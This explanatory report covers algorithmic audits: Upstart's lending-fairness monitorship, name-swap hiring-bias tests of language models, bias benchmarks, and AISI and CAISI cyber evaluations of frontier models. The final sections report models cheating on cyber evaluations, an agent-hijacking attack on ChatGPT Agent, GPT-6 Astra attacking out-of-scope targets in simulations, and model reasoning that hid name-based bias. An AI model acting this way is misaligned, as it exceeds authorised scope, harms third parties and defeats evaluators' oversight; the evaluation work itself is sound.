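In the first quarter of 2021, only Black applicants' approval ratio was below 0.90. Women were also approved less often than men, but the difference was smaller. Hispanic applicants, Asian applicants and people aged 62 or over were approved more often than their comparison groups. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced some price disparities, all below the threshold. Only Black applicants were again below 0.90 in a second test, on data from the third quarter of 2021, and in Upstart's own figures for early 2022. Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of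 racial inequities" in comments reported in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

The public versions of the reports leave out the exact ratios as commercially sensitive. A reader can learn that Black applicants' ratio was under 0.90 but not whether it was 0.89 or 0.60. A New York hiring audit is more informative in this one respect, even though its auditor has far less access.

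### Testing whether inputs stand in for race, sex or age

A close proxy is an input that helps a model only, or mainly, because it is correlated with a protected characteristic. Neighbourhood is a common example, because American housing is so segregated. The monitor looked for proxies by training separate, simpler models to guess borrowers' race, sex and age from Upstart's inputs. It scored the guesses on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, and compared them with random guesses weighted by the size of each group:

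| Characteristic | Random guess | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The monitor considered the improvements for race and sex too small to suggest proxies. That is a matter of judgement, particularly for sex, but a second test, which ranked the inputs individually, found none that strongly predicted either.

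Age was different, as one would expect given how many lengths of time credit records contain. Relman Colfax therefore retrained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older borrowers, with and without the inputs that best predicted age. If these inputs had helped only by separating old from young, they would not have improved accuracy within either group. Removing them reduced accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount, so the monitor concluded that they were not merely proxies for age. It still advised Upstart to limit how much detail the model receives from some of them, such as the year of an applicant's latest degree.

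These tests examine the inputs one at a time or all together, but a machine-learning model also combines inputs internally. Two harmless-looking inputs could together identify a group, and the monitor could not tell whether this happened. For the race tests, the monitor did not fully know what the inputs were, because it worked with generic labels instead of names. It found no evidence of proxies but did not rule them out.

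### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An auditor cannot tell from an impact ratio of 0.85 whether the company could have done better. The monitor could investigate this because it had a working copy of the core model. The monitor removed different combinations of inputs, adjusted the settings that control training, retrained the model each time and measured accuracy and disparities. Upstart then retrained promising versions in its own environment to check the results.

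The monitor would recommend a version that narrowed the gap for Black applicants only if it did not push another group's ratio below 0.90, significantly worsen a ratio already below 0.90, or predict risk much less accurately for another group. Small losses were acceptable. In one hypothetical case, an alternative raises Black applicants' ratio from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers women's from 0.99 to 0.98, which a rule against any deterioration would reject.

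Two of the many versions received most of the monitor's attention:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

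The error score covers both default and early repayment. Model 2 predicted default as accurately as Upstart's model, which eases the worry that using it would mean lending to people who could not repay. Model 4 did worse among the riskiest borrowers. The profit estimates may overstate the cost of switching because they assume that the predictions of Upstart's model are correct, although the monitor found that it predicted too many defaults.

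The monitor, Relman Colfax, would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced the model that Model 2 was based on before the monitor finished its analysis. Relman Colfax instead advised the company to repeat the search on current and future versions of its model, and to adopt an alternative if one met the conditions.

### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and most of the conditions for an alternative, but it rejected the test of whether an alternative was accurate enough.

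To measure accuracy, Upstart splits its borrower records into parts, trains the model on all but one and calculates the error on the part left out, repeating this until it has left out each part once. The error varies from part to part. Using five parts, the monitor calculated that the average error had a standard error of 10 points, meaning that on similar data the average would fall within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it released the model, so an alternative would serve the business reasonably well if its average error was at most 10 points higher. Model 2 was within this limit, but Model 4 was not.

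Upstart measures the difference between two models on each part of the same data. Suppose its model has errors of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five parts, while an alternative has errors of 485, 495, 505, 515 and 525. Upstart's model averages 500, with a standard error of about 7, so the monitor would treat the alternative's average of 505 as comparable. Upstart would point out that the alternative was 5 points worse on every part.

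Upstart has the better method for detecting a difference, because a part of the data that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other too. The monitor replied that a difference can be real and still too small to matter. It had trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This result supports the monitor's reply but doesn't settle the question, because the monitor had used later data to choose which inputs to drop.

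The monitor's tolerance is also somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on how precisely one measures the average rather than on how much accuracy lenders need. With 15 measurements instead of five, the formula gave a tolerance of about 5 points, though the monitor thought that was too narrow because the measurements overlapped. For a company with much more data, the tolerance would be close to zero. A limit based on the money lost would be easier to defend, if the parties could agree on how to estimate it.

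A more serious problem with Upstart's rule is that a company could search for a less discriminatory alternative before every update and almost never adopt one. A company trains its existing model to do well on its chosen measure of accuracy, so an alternative will often do at least slightly worse, and any measurable loss would disqualify it. Relman Colfax warned that such testing risked becoming "window-dressing". Some other lenders tolerate a 5% deterioration on a common accuracy measure, but Upstart answered that its business is different because it relies on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy.

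By March 2024 neither regulators nor courts had set a precise standard, and the monitor acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart. According to a joint announcement published by Upstart, the company claimed that its own alternative could substantially reduce approval disparities. The monitor did not validate that claim.

### Upstart's model and the banks' limits

The banks apply their requirements before Upstart's model assesses an applicant, and their maximum interest rates afterward. In a letter to Upstart, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2020), a federal regulator, described the model as assessing applicants who had already met the partner banks' initial criteria. The monitor excluded applicants whom every bank would have turned away, so it could attribute the disparities it found mainly to Upstart. It also compared the applicant pool before and after the banks' requirements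 in early 2021 and found nearly the same mix of groups. This suggests that the requirements did not exclude one group much more than another, but the monitor did not test any individual bank's policy.

The maximum rates are harder to separate from the model. If Upstart's model gives Black applicants higher rates on average, a bank with a low maximum will turn more of them away, and the disparity will appear in approvals, while a bank with a high maximum will lend to more of them at those rates, and the disparity will appear in prices. Upstart's predictions are the same in both cases, but each bank sets its own maximum, so an approval ratio results partly from the model and partly from the bank's choice.

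The monitor's main test in 2021 used the limits of one bank that handled a significant share of Upstart's loans and had the most permissive maximum rate. By the monitor's reasoning, approval disparities could be larger at a stricter bank. Banks also attract different applicants, so the result cannot replace an audit of each partner. The monitor did not study marketing either.

The records also leave out anyone who was refused a loan. Upstart finds out whether applicants repay only if it approves them and they accept. If it wrongly classed reliable applicants as risky in the past, the records could not be used to correct that mistake in its model or the monitor's alternatives. Access to the model's weights would not help, because nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid.

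The monitor also did not compare Upstart with other lenders. It said that credit models often show this kind of disparity for at least one group. That is consistent with Upstart's description of an industry-wide problem, but it does not support the company's claim to be among the fairest in the market. Another lender might use different inputs or be able to reduce its disparity without losing accuracy.

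### From the model to the company's procedures

When Upstart replaced its model, Model 2 became an alternative to a model the company no longer used. The advice on when to test, what size of disparity should prompt a search for alternatives, and when to adopt one still applied. The monitorship ended with the fourth report, and it is up to Upstart whether to follow that advice on later versions.

The Massachusetts attorney general's July 2025 settlement with Earnest, a student lender, also dealt with both a lending system and the organisation running it. The complaint concerned Earnest's lending outcomes and its lack of internal testing. Investigators can establish a lack of testing from a company's records and staff without rebuilding its model, and it is a failing even if the outcomes later prove fair. But as with the face classifiers in *Gender Shades*, someone still has to run the missing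 test to learn how large a disparity was, and build alternative models to learn whether it was avoidable.

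## Testing language models for hiring bias without an employer

Relman Colfax needed Upstart's cooperation to test its lending model, and an auditor in New York needs an employer's records. But anyone with a paid account can test a general-purpose language model for hiring bias, because the researcher supplies the résumés, the job and the instructions. The results show how the underlying model responds to those instructions, which may not resemble any that an employer uses.

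### Swapping the names

The standard experiment repeats Bertrand and Mullainathan's fictitious-résumé study with the model in the employer's place. The researcher gives the model versions of a résumé that differ only in the name, which suggests a race or sex. The prompt stays the same, and the model outputs either a score for the candidate or a decision on whether to offer an interview. After repeating this with many résumés and names, the researcher compares the groups' scores or interview rates.

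Suppose a model selects 100 of 200 candidates for interviews when their résumés have white-sounding names, and 112 when the same résumés have Black-sounding names. If that gap of 6 percentage points is larger than the variation the model shows when it receives the same résumé twice, the names must have caused it, since the qualifications are identical. New York City's bias audits cannot isolate a cause in this way.

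### What happened when the prompt named a company

Earlier studies had found that a prompt telling the model not to discriminate could remove most of the measured bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still worked in prompts that looked more like a real employer's. They used 111 real résumés from the information technology field. They included one of four anti-bias instructions in every prompt and averaged the results across the four. To some prompts they added the name, location and workplace culture of a real company, such as Meta or General Motors, with details taken partly from its careers page. To others they added an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

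Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, responded as follows:

| Added to the prompt | Form of answer | Gap in interview rates by race |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes or no | Near zero |
| Description of Meta | Yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| Description of Meta | Reasoning, then yes or no | None measurable |
| Description of Meta and the top-10% rule | Reasoning, then yes or no | The gap returned |

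For the last row, Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the top-10% rule. Four models with publicly available weights showed the same fragility. The gap for one of them, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points when the prompt described Meta.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gap was about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description of its culture, which suggests that those phrases did not cause it. They did not establish what did.

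Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. A recruiter reviewing the rejections one by one would have seen only ordinary reasons.

The same gap in percentage points can also produce different impact ratios. A 9-point gap gives a ratio of 0.85 if a model selects 60% of one group and 51% of another, but 0.55 if it selects 20% and 11%. The selection rate depends on how many people the employer wants to interview, which a researcher can only guess. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, and that their prompts usually lacked the detailed job description that nearly every real employer would provide.

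### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the model. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. They ran the model on invented scenarios about people of different races, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference between the averages as a "direction" for race. They did the same for sex. Then, as the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. For a single direction the change is

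v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v is the original activation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint. If texts about white people average 4 along the direction and texts about Black people average 10, every activation moves to 7, and everything at right angles to that direction stays the same.

This reduced the gap to less than 2.5 points in every test on the four open models, and usually to less than 1. It also worked on résumés that had no names but hinted at race through an alumni group, such as one for Howard University, a historically Black institution, or one for Georgetown. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model.

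Editing a commercial model's activations requires access to its internals, which only the developer has. A vendor that rents the model can rewrite the prompt, but that was the less reliable remedy here. This is a practical reason to examine the underlying model even when the harm occurs at an employer.

### Looking for the least biased model

A vendor choosing between models might want to know which is least biased, and developers often publish benchmark scores that appear to answer this. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, call many such benchmarks "trick tests" because they use contrived snippets of text to provoke a stereotype. In one, the model reads a sentence about a physician and a secretary and has to say which of them "he" refers to. Another measures how likely the model is to follow the words "accountant is" with a male or female word.

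Lum and colleagues compared these with what they call RUTEd ("realistic use and tangible effects") evaluations. They had seven models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners. They then measured how far each model was from an even balance of men and women, whether it wrote about men more often than women overall, and how closely it followed occupational stereotypes.

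Of the three sizes of Llama 2 tested, the middle one was the least biased on all three trick tests. It was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of realistic task and measure, fewer than the three expected from picking a size at random. Results also agreed little across the realistic tasks, so a developer could not replace the trick tests with a single better benchmark and apply its result everywhere.

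This is a small study of models that developers replaced long ago. None of the tasks was a hiring decision, and the researchers wrote the prompts instead of collecting them from users. The study does not prove that benchmarks never predict bias in use, but anyone who relies on a benchmark for hiring should have evidence that it predicts bias there.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran a larger comparison, giving ten bias tests to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. All the tests concerned gender and occupations. In one, the model had to choose between two equally qualified candidates and could not answer that they were tied.

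Guey and colleagues report that eight of the ten tests detected bias. The other two used such direct questions about stereotypes that the models mostly gave neutral answers. The count of eight is generous because the measure averages the size of each model's bias and ignores its direction, so random variation alone would produce a figure above zero. In two of the eight tests, the bias had no stable direction, and in a third the effect was very small. The other five results are convincing because in each test the bias kept the same direction in at least 95% of repeated samples of the test questions.

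The tests did not agree on which models were most biased. Guey and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. The tests scored 0.07, while random rankings would average 0.12 and exceed 0.23 only 5% of the time. Leaving out the one test the researchers had built themselves made little difference.

The group the models favoured also varied by test. In the forced hiring choice they favoured women, but when they wrote descriptions of imaginary people or worked out whom a pronoun referred to, they followed male stereotypes. In a version about social class, they picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, while their descriptions of people still leaned mildly towards class stereotypes. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between candidates by name. That is arguably the right response, but it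 left the model without a score and out of the ranking.

The tests disagree over rankings, perhaps because they measure different things or because they measure the same thing too imprecisely to separate models that are nearly alike. To try to find out which, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models as a positive control, creating bigger differences between the models. They measured each test's reliability by splitting its questions in half and checking how similarly the two halves ranked the models, with 1 meaning perfect reliability. One test's reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71, but the tests still disagreed about the ranking. The researchers concluded that the tests probably measure different things.

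The control is weaker than it looks, partly because it left out the two most reliable tests, including the hiring choice. Of the six tests it included, two still gave no usable signal, and the reliability of two others rose only to 0.22 and 0.13. Even if those last two measured the same bias, their expected correlation would be only about √(0.22 × 0.13), or 0.17. Poor agreement between such imprecise tests is weak evidence about what they measure. The hiring choice and the written descriptions gave results in opposite directions, which is better evidence because both results were stable. Either way, a score from one of these tests cannot support a vendor's claim to have chosen the least biased model.

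### AgentFairBench and the problem of small effects

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) presents a name-swap test of decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. Each invented profile appears under six kinds of name: white, Black and Hispanic, each male and female. In the hiring cases, the model decides whether to advance the candidate and gives a score out of 100. It receives each version separately and more than once, so the researchers can measure how much its answers vary by chance.

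An earlier draft of the paper miscalculated the disparity. The researchers divided the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the difference between two runs on the same input, and interpreted the result, about 2.4, as substantial disparity. But the range of six normally distributed scores is on average 2.25 times as large as the difference between two, even if the names have no effect. The original finding was therefore almost entirely an artefact of comparing six scores with two.

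After correcting this, the researchers also tested whether the same group tended to come last across many profiles. They found a consistent difference in four of the 34 combinations of model, subject and prompt style they tried, all in hiring. Profiles with names suggesting white men scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one of the four, the model advanced 50% of the profiles under white men's names and 65% under Black women's names, an impact ratio of 0.77.

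The direction of the gap matches the results of Karvonen and Marks and of the forced hiring choice, which makes it more credible. But the test used only 24 hiring profiles, and three of the four models came from one company. Morla and colleagues say the direction is the finding they would most expect a replication to overturn. Names also suggest social class, and two of the models that rated the names usually took Hispanic ones to belong to immigrants, so a gap between names does not isolate the effect of race.

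Morla and colleagues call the benchmark "a pre-deployment screen, not a compliance audit", mainly because a compliance audit calculates impact ratios from a particular organisation's real applicants, whereas the benchmark's profiles are invented. They describe a pass as necessary but not sufficient evidence of fairness. "Necessary" is a little strong, because a vendor's instructions might remove a disparity that appears under the benchmark's prompt.

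### From a biased score to a lost job

Fairness researchers have a broader reason to want tests that resemble real use, since a model's output harms an applicant only if somebody acts on it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers, each adding more context. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, which in hiring would include whether a model scores identical résumés differently. The human interaction layer covers what people do with the output, such as whether a recruiter defers to a low score or reads the résumé anyway. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions and the economy.

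The scheme draws on safety engineering, where investigators learned that a system can fail because of how its parts interact, even when each part works as designed. Weidinger and colleagues regard capability tests as an early indicator of harm but think an evaluator also needs the other layers to judge whether harm will occur. Most of the existing generative AI evaluations they collected in October 2023 were in the capability layer.

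One effect they place in the systemic layer is "algorithmic monoculture", in which many people come to depend on the same system. They mention it when discussing knowledge and creative work, but the logic applies to hiring too. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model with the same prompt and cut-off, the chance is 20%. Neither an audit of one employer nor a test that only compared average scores by race and sex would detect this.

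The software around the model matters as well. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that prompts, filters, databases and user settings change one another's effects, and that each company in the chain can usually see only the parts it manages. Testing the model alone misses these interactions, and testing the finished application from outside doesn't show which part produced the result. The paper gives illustrations but doesn't measure how often this happens. Hiring software is an obvious case. If a vendor's filter deletes names before the model reads the résumé, the result of a name-swap test on the model no longer applies directly. The filter may still fail to prevent bias, because the models in Karvonen and Marks's experiment could infer race from an alumni group.

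### Why test the model anyway

Model tests are still useful, partly because they cost so little. Morla and colleagues put the cost of running all their public cases, 1,080 decisions, at about $2.20 with one of Anthropic's smaller models. A vendor could afford to repeat the test whenever the developer released a new version of the model, without waiting for a yearly audit.

Researchers can also test a model before it harms anyone, whereas historical data come from people whom the tool may already have rejected unfairly. If researchers publicly report a serious defect, they warn every vendor that uses the model. A small employer with 40 applicants could not find the same defect in its own records.

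Researchers working without a deployer can also search much more widely. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, used a government survey of how Americans spend their time to generate everyday decisions, such as what to order for lunch or whether to call a nurse about a child's fever. They had GPT-5.4 act as people of different races, genders and political views, and found 506 cases in which its choices differed between groups. No regulator requires audits of most such decisions.

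The total does not show how common bias is. The researchers were looking for differences, allowed up to three rewrites of a scenario that failed to produce one, and did not adjust their statistics for the repeated attempts, so some cases are probably due to chance. The atlas is useful as a list of places to look for bias, but it is poor evidence about how the model would rate a résumé, because the model was playing the person instead of judging them.

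### What carries over to an employer's hiring system

A finding of bias carries over better than a finding of no bias. If a model scores identical résumés differently under one reasonable prompt, every vendor using it has a reason to check its own product. A clean result under one prompt is much less informative, because in Karvonen and Marks's experiment the gap appeared after they added no more than a company description. Claims about a particular hiring system need further evidence:

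| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This model can treat identical résumés differently because of the name | A name-swap test of this version of the model |
| This vendor's screener does so for this job | The same test with the vendor's prompt and filters and the employer's job description |
| This employer passes one group at a lower rate | The employer's cut-off and the results of its actual applicants |
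| The employer's final decisions disadvantage that group | Records of what recruiters did with the scores |

The cut-off determines how much a small bias matters. Suppose a screener takes two points off men's scores, and men and women would otherwise score equally well. With a cut-off of 60, half of each group would pass without the deduction. If 8% of all men would have scored 60 or 61, they now fail, so 42% of men and 50% of women pass, a ratio of 0.84. With a cut-off of 80, only 10% of each group would pass without the deduction. If 3% of all men would have scored 80 or 81, then 7% of men and 10% of women pass, a ratio of 0.70.

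An auditor with access to the employer's configured screener could run matched names through it and compare the result with the impact ratio for real applicants. If the matched names scored the same but the ratio was 0.70, the auditor would look at other features of the résumés, the cut-off and the mix of people applying. Conversely, if the men who applied happened to be better qualified, the ratio could be 1.00 despite the two-point deduction, and the auditor would find the deduction only by testing matched names.

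## Testing frontier models before release

The harm from a biased hiring score depends on the employer's cut-off, job description and applicants. Frontier auditors look for abilities that depend much less on the customer. If a language model can work out how to break into a company's network, that ability is in the weights and goes into every product built on the model, from coding assistants to homework tutors. Testing the model can therefore give early warning about many products, including ones that nobody has built yet.

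A product may still prevent its users from reaching the ability, but many of the safeguards are outside the model. OpenAI describes three layers of protection against cyber abuse: training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, classifiers that screen for them, and detection after the fact so that the company can act against abusers. Only the refusals are in the weights, so someone who stole the weights could run the model without the other two layers and could try to train the refusals away.

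Anyone who downloads a model with published weights is in the same position as the thief. A developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied this safeguard in openly available protein models and found that further training might undo it. AISI also found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

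Auditors of frontier models want to know what a model can do with its safeguards removed and how well those safeguards work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, puts these questions into separate stages. A capability assessment comes first. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the developer adds safeguards and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

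### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when an evaluator tries to get its best performance. The evaluator starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and what they already have. For a test called The Last Ones, AISI assumed that an attacker was already inside a small, weakly defended company network and was using a model to take over the rest of it. The test therefore does not cover how the attacker got in.

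The evaluator then needs a task that represents the threat. The Last Ones, for example, is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI also gives models shorter "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden text. The Frontier Model Forum advises outside reviewers to check whether such challenges measure the ability to attack or only skill at puzzles. Biology tests have a similar problem, because a model may answer questions about pathogens using general knowledge of microbiology without being able to help anyone make a weapon. A cyber range is more convincing than a short challenge because the model has to connect many steps.

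A language model only outputs text, so the evaluator also needs a harness, the software that gives the model prompts, tools and memory and lets it retry. The harness runs the model's commands and returns the results. Changing the harness can change the score, even if the model's weights stay the same.

Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. Much of it is giving the model enough time, which evaluators count in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Within that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always succeeded on five of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. A low token limit can therefore make a model look less capable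 than it is. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and thinks that recent models would do better still with more.

Average scores can be hard to interpret. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model had completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The seven unsuccessful runs must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the older model's average, so most of the improvement came from the three complete runs.

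Whether 3 in 10 is a low score depends on how often an attacker can try. If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Developers sometimes build repeated attempts into the score. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), OpenAI counts one of its cyber ranges as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would have an 81% chance of passing such a range. Evaluators also have to read the records of successful runs, because a model may have broken the rules of the exercise. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

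The last step is to infer a risk from the score. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. It would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended network, because the range had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. This inference is careful, but it is not an estimate of harm, which would also depend on how many attackers can use the model and how many real networks are that weak.

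### Two scores for one model on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which a system has to work out the rules as it goes. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Context management determines what information remains available to the model when the record of its earlier moves becomes too long to read in full.

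ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, so it is the right one for comparing Astra with a competitor. The higher figure is a better guide to what Astra can do when somebody tailors the harness to it. If the test had measured a dangerous capability and a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80%, the choice of harness would have determined whether the promise applied. A determined attacker would choose the harness that worked best, so an evaluator estimating danger should try to do the same.

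### Which model AISI tested

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved version of the weights) had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. Ten runs per version is a small sample. If both versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time by luck. But it also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 runs, which makes a real improvement more likely. AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones also changed, from 2 of 10 in the evaluation that Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes to 3 of 10 in AISI's May report.

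Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that a public argument about Mythos Preview was confused because the model had two versions. Some commentators said that it was no better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, which was nearly right for the early internal checkpoint. The version that Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April was much stronger. Epoch AI takes this to be the newer checkpoint in AISI's May report. If that is correct, AISI's April result was for a weaker model than the one the partners already had, although both had the same name.

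An audit report should therefore identify the exact checkpoint, much as a New York hiring audit ought to say which version of a screener produced its data. AISI's four main cyber reports of 2026 had different objects:

| Report | What AISI tested | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | The Last Ones, no defenders | Finished 3 of 10 runs |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones, no defenders | Finished 6 of 10 runs |
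| September | GPT-6 Astra before release, cyber classifiers off | Fully simulated security tests | Attacked forbidden targets more often than two earlier models |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, cyber safeguards off | Zero Energy, a better-protected network | Finished every completed run |

The September and December results come from tests of models without some of the protections that ordinary customers encounter. AISI can request these versions as a trusted testing partner, and it acknowledges that the public does not get them.

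### The harder network

The Last Ones was poorly defended, and its designers had planted a route through it. AISI's December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), describes a range that addressed these weaknesses. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, helped to review the design. AISI had not expected any public model to finish the range in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

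Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 12, and an infrastructure fault cut the other run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run against 42.6 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

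GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on Zero Energy, so its true success rate there is likely, at the usual 95% confidence level, to be at least 78%. But every run used the same network, so this is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed on a different one. AISI's checks had also missed a misconfigured router, which let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords. The models therefore began further inside the network than AISI had intended. AISI will correct this and test starting points both inside and outside the network.

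Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. Zero Energy also had no cloud services or real users, so a real company's network would be different, though not necessarily harder to attack. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could get past a capable security team.

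A separate evaluation gives some support for that second warning. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluation firm Irregular, reports that the model succeeded in 59% of attempts at a set of long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the firm's evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, essentially the same as Sol. A model may therefore improve at getting through a network without improving equally at staying unnoticed.

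AISI nevertheless regards its December results as a minimum. Better software, a larger budget or a human helper could have improved them. This is compatible with the NCSC's caution, because an evaluator can underestimate a model while also giving it an easy target. In that case, the score alone doesn't show how the model would do against a real company.

### Putting the safeguards back

To find out what an ordinary customer could do with a model, an auditor has to test it with its safeguards on. AISI evaluated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards separately from its cyber abilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. But for certain kinds of malicious request, the effort experts needed to get past the safeguards differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

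A finished product can also have weaknesses that the model does not. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found. At first CAISI thought that the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and this attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer that the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to.

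The attack depended on conventional software flaws in the product, so testing the weights alone would have missed it. But testing only ChatGPT Agent would have given a poor idea of what the model could do if it were stolen. CAISI's exercise did have a practical advantage for OpenAI, which could repair the product without training a new model.

### When the auditor tests behaviour instead of ability

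Some evaluators test what a model tends to do, as well as what it can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes one such test. After several incidents in which AI agents attacked real organisations during security tests, including the breach of Hugging Face in July, AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would do something similar. It used other language models to simulate the whole environment, so no real system was at risk, and it turned off the classifiers meant to block such activity. Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

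OpenAI reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, known as a system card, OpenAI says that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as Sol did.

Both findings can be true. Most of a company's coding tasks probably give a model little reason to attack anyone, while AISI built its scenarios around situations in which models had misbehaved before. A customer who wants help with ordinary programming should give more weight to OpenAI's comparison, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in a good result. AISI's is more relevant to someone who plans to let the model act freely in a security exercise.

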